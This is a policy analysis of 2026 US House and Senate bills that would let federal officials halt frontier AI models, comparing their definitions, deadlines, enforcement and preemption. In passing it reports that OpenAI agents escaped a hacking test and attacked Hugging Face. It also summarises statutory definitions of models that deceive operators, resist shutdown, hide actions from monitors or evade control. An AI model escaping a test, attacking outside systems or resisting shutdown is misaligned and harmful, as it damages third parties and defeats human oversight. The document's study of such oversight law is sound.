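The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two events in 2026. In one, OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. In the other, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because their hacking abilities were so advanced, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

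The bill may not cover either the OpenAI or the Anthropic case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the testing exclusion no longer applied once the agents escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The Anthropic case is less likely to be covered. As Lieu's office describes it, the concern was what the models could do, and a dangerous ability is not a covered incident.

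The sponsors could fix both problems by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment and by letting the secretary act on strong evidence of an impending incident. The bill already mentions "credible risk," but only in describing the scale of responses companies might have to be capable of.

The bill's published text has a printing date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack. The attack therefore probably helped draw attention to the bill but did not prompt the sponsors to write it.

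### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce act before an incident by suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill, H.R. 9925, is from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

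The FRONTIER Act would therefore cover a model that helped novices make nerve agents in laboratory tests, even if no customer had used it, while the Kill Switch Act would not. The Kill Switch Act would cover a model in public use that hid its actions from a monitor, even if the possible damage was small, but the FRONTIER Act would do so only if the behavior pointed to a much larger danger.

Commerce would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it could skip both if the danger was too imminent.

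If Commerce serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. If the developer waits until that day, Commerce has until April 10 to decide. The provisional order lapses on April 15, 45 days after it began, and Commerce can replace it with a final order only while it is still in effect. Commerce could therefore have as few as five days left to issue the final order. If it missed the April 15 deadline, it could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

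A final order issued on April 12 would last 90 days, until July 11. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would have to make a new written finding each time. The secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger ended, and respond within 14 days to a developer's request to lift it.

During the provisional stage, courts could review the order only to hear a constitutional claim. This is harsher than the Kill Switch Act, which lets a company go to court right away. Restricting review prevents a judge from suspending an order before the government has assembled its evidence, but a mistaken order could keep a leading product off the market for six weeks. The 45-day limit makes that risk easier to accept.

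An order would also cover modified versions of the model, even under a new name, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had independently downloaded published weights could keep using them.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the Kill Switch Act, but a person who did so willfully could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

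### Closing off other emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would give the executive branch some powers and take away others. Its emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground under another law would be unenforceable unless that law expressly referred to the section, and the developer could sue to stop the action.

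The clause would make it harder for Commerce to repeat what it did with the export law. The department could still give a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools away from foreign buyers, and a court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason. Even so, the clause addresses a problem seen with the power grid, where officials relied on an older, looser emergency law and did not use the newer, more limited one.

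The exclusivity clause would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which does not refer to it. Suppose Congress passed both bills unchanged and Homeland Security ordered a shutdown after a model attacked several hospitals. The developer could argue that the department was acting on an imminent catastrophic risk, which only Commerce may address. Homeland Security could reply that it was responding to an incident that had already happened. Congress would need to settle this in advance to avoid a dispute during an attack.

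### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on June 2. It covered subjects from fraud to job training, and its title on frontier models was the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. The draft did not provide for emergency orders.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
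|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When an outside assessor must refer a case for government action | A developer's violation of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A model's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who receives the referral, and when | Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, within 7 days | Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours |
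| What the government can do | Seek fines and a court order to comply with the rules | The same, and order the model suspended or restricted |
| Report on gaps in legal authority | Yearly, from January 2028 | None |
| Money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $100 million a year | None |
| State laws it would block | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
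| End date | Three years after enactment for the main rules | None |

The July bill also changed the assessor's duty. Both versions would give an assessor seven days to report that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer held, and the report would have to assess whether the problem posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the June draft, the report would have gone to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who could not halt a model. The assessor would have had to refer the case for enforcement only if the developer had broken the audit rules. The July bill would base referral on the danger instead and send the case to the official who can order a halt.

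The June draft would have required large developers to follow the safety plans they published, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce that requirement. If a company's plan promised to withdraw any model that attacked outside systems, the court's order might have worked like a halt. The court could have required much less of a company whose plan made few commitments.

The June draft followed the groundwork approach closely. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have reviewed incident reports and audits, looked for gaps in the center's legal authority and recommended that Congress make changes. The July bill omitted this step and granted the center the authority.

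OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came on July 21, and the FRONTIER Act's printed text is dated July 22. The emergency section is 16 pages long, with detailed rules on hearings, renewals and appeals, so the sponsors probably began writing it before the announcement. The public record does not show when they decided to add it.

Most of the FRONTIER Act still concerns information. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called it "still a visibility bill at heart," with a "big stick" attached. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to report incidents and publish information about its models. Larger developers would also have to write safety plans and hire auditors. The largest, roughly five companies by that analysis, would need continuing assessment by an organization licensed by Commerce.

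The emergency power would take effect immediately, but these duties would start later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the secretary could issue an order that day. Commerce would have until August 28 to set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish safety plans, and assessments would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take a client. The government could therefore shut down a model long before it had the reports and assessments it would use to decide when a shutdown was needed.

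The secretary must support a final order with a technical assessment if the department has published relevant methods, but can issue an order before such methods exist. This allows a quick response during the first year, when an order would also be most likely to rest on poor evidence.

The bill also provides no general funding, and its registration fee would pay only for running the registry. One new official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Obernolte's other bill, H.R. 9363, would fund the testing center. Commerce would probably need both laws to use the emergency power well.

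### Moran's two bills

Representative Moran introduced his reporting bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25 and the Kill Switch Act with Lieu four weeks later. The two bills mostly do not cover the same companies or use the same terms, which suggests that he did not design the reporting bill as groundwork for the shutdown bill.

| | Reporting bill (H.R. 9477) | Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Homeland Security, through CISA |
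| Models covered | Those above ability thresholds that Commerce sets | Those that used more than $100 million of computing |
| Revenue requirement | None | $500 million a year from the technology |
| What a company reports | Seven kinds of activity, including dangerous abilities, theft and near misses | Four kinds of incident |
| Treatment of tests | Exempts behavior a test was designed to elicit, if the model is not in public use and the behavior is unlikely to recur there | Exempts anything that happens in structured testing |
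| Deadline | 7 days | 15 days |

The bills are most similar in enforcement. Both would let the department issue subpoenas and investigate abroad where the law allows. Both would cap the ordinary fine at $2 million a day and require the department to consider good faith. Their definitions also overlap in substance, since both cover a model that deceives its operators or resists shutdown, but neither bill refers to the other.

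The differences would cause practical problems. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from a very capable model, and the model starts ignoring instructions to shut down. If Commerce had designated the model, the company would have to report this within seven days, and Commerce could pass the report to Homeland Security. But the company's revenue would be too low for Homeland Security to order a shutdown, unless CISA had already changed the definition. A larger company would have to report the same event to two departments on two schedules.

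The bills also complement each other in some ways. Reports to Commerce would arrive eight days sooner than those to Homeland Security, and those to Commerce would cover abilities and near misses that could warn officials of a coming incident.

Moran has described the reporting bill as an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS noted, citing Reuters. Such a law could be a first step toward emergency powers or could stand alone. Commerce would consult AI developers and other experts in developing its thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The simplest way to connect the bills would be for the Kill Switch Act to cover every model on Commerce's list.

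### What an emergency official could use

The other preparedness measures vary widely in how much they would help an official who later received halt authority.

| Measure | What it would supply | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | Reports within seven days; a list of dangerous models | Covers only models that Commerce designates |
| S. 2938 | Government testers with access to weights; a yearly plan for stronger oversight | No new money; no duty to report incidents |
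| S. 5061 | A registry; three weeks of NSA testing before release | Covers only models headed for release |
| H.R. 9363 | A permanent testing center with its own budget authorization | Companies can decline; no government may use what they share to regulate them |
| H.R. 9333 | A public database of flaws | Depends on volunteers |
| Section 6601 | NSA experience with developers' security | Companies can decline; concerns theft and sabotage by foreign states |

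The halt bills have already borrowed some definitions from earlier bills. The FRONTIER Act uses the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations that appeared in Senator Romney's 2024 bill and S. 2938. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario resembles the one in S. 2938, covering a system that changes its safety rules without permission, defies instructions or undermines shutdown. But the Kill Switch Act counts defying instructions only where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure. Such borrowing is useful even when the first version is flawed, because a definition that is only awkward in a testing program can be dangerous in a law that lets an official shut down a product.

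Borrowed thresholds can also leave gaps in emergency powers. Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would not reach a dangerous model trained with less computing unless that model was derived from one already under an order.

The preparedness bills would contribute less to reporting and testing, because both halt bills have their own reporting rules and the FRONTIER Act adds its own assessors. Halt authority therefore does not legally depend on any of the preparedness bills. An official would still make better decisions with help from government testers who had worked with the models for several years, and neither halt bill would create such a staff.

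The sponsors' histories give some support to the claim that the milder bills lay the groundwork for emergency powers. In September 2024 Obernolte cosponsored a bill that would have had NIST convene people to discuss whether to track AI incidents. Less than two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. Moran went from proposing reports to proposing shutdown orders in a month. Working on the milder bills did not convince either man that Congress had done enough. But each may have wanted halt authority from the start, in which case the earlier bills did not lead him to it.

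As a group, the bills have not moved steadily toward stronger powers. In December 2024, before any of the bills from the 119th Congress, Romney proposed letting Commerce refuse a release. Most of the bills that followed were weaker.

### Evidence that preparedness replaces stronger powers

The best support for the claim that the AI bills replace emergency powers is the provision Congress enacted, section 6601, which offers only advice. The House version of its NSA playbook would have identified when AI security needs government involvement, which might have helped make a case for more than advice, but Congress dropped that part before passing the provision. S. 2938, which would have the Energy Department draft a plan for permanent federal oversight, has not moved.

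The restriction on using companies' information has a similar effect. The June draft and H.R. 9363 contain the same rule, which could keep an official from using a developer's own files to justify an emergency order. Supporters reasonably argue that companies would otherwise share less. But Congress could add H.R. 9477's exception for responding to a danger, which would protect companies from routine enforcement without shielding a dangerous model.

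Limits on state law are a more direct form of replacement, since Congress would remove rules that exist or might soon exist. For three years, the June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI development, though not laws about models already in use. The FRONTIER Act would block fewer laws, but permanently. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The ban would also cover requirements related to catastrophic risks that make developers obtain certification or approval before release.

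The FRONTIER Act does not clearly prevent a state from creating its own shutdown power. The exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials, and an order to stop a model is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. A developer would argue that such a state law conflicts with the federal system. If the sponsors want Commerce to be the only authority that can halt a model, the bill should say so.

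Votes in Congress also fit the replacement claim, but they are weak evidence for it. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously, and the full House passed the terrorism assessment bill without a recorded vote. Neither halt bill has had similar success. However, mild bills usually pass more easily than strong ones, whether or not anyone sees them as alternatives. Showing replacement would require evidence that members declined to support halt authority because a preparedness bill had satisfied them, and none has appeared publicly.

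Congress could also treat halt authority as a replacement for slower regulation. A member could vote for the Kill Switch Act and then oppose safety standards, arguing that the government can always shut off a dangerous model. That would be a mistake, because a shutdown order cannot recall published weights or undo an attack that takes 13 hours.

### What sponsors, companies and critics say

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act generally want Congress to grant the power before a disaster. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question." Lieu argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. This is a persuasive reason not to wait for the preparedness bills. Commerce has already shut down models under a law written for exports, so without a power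 that has set rules, the government may improvise one.

Some supporters see the shutdown bill as groundwork for something larger. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, called it a step in the right direction and said that more work is needed on the risk of human extinction. Companies worried that regulation will gradually expand could cite his comments as evidence.

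Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, compared the bill to car brakes and argued that companies able to stop their AI agents will release products faster and win more customers. The comparison fits the rule requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, but it fits government orders less well because drivers control their own brakes.

Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was whether companies should be able to shut their systems down, so the result does not show how many voters would let a federal official decide.

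Companies have said little publicly about whether preparedness measures should come before emergency powers. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic has proposed mandatory incident reports, which suggests that it accepts at least that part of the preparatory measures.

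TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would also disrupt customers who had built their operations on the model. A hospital might be scheduling surgery with the same model that someone else was using to attack a bank. The Kill Switch Act would have CISA consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but it would not require companies to provide backups. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce limit its restrictions to certain users or uses, which could allow the hospital to keep its access if the developer could tell the customers apart.

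The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a republished news account, reports that the Trump administration has argued heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. That objection applies more to halt authority than to preparedness bills. But the administration has used emergency powers against an AI company, so it does not oppose all federal intervention. The FRONTIER Act would limit a president's use of those powers, which could give the White House a separate reason to oppose it.

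### Status in December 2026

Neither halt bill has become law, and autumn reporting describes no committee vote on either. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. The bill's sponsors include Republicans Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Trahan and Scott Peters. Steptoe's August list showed only the two original sponsors for the Kill Switch Act.

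Among the preparedness bills, H.R. 9363 and the terrorism assessment bill have advanced furthest, and most of the others remain in their first committees. Both kinds of bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
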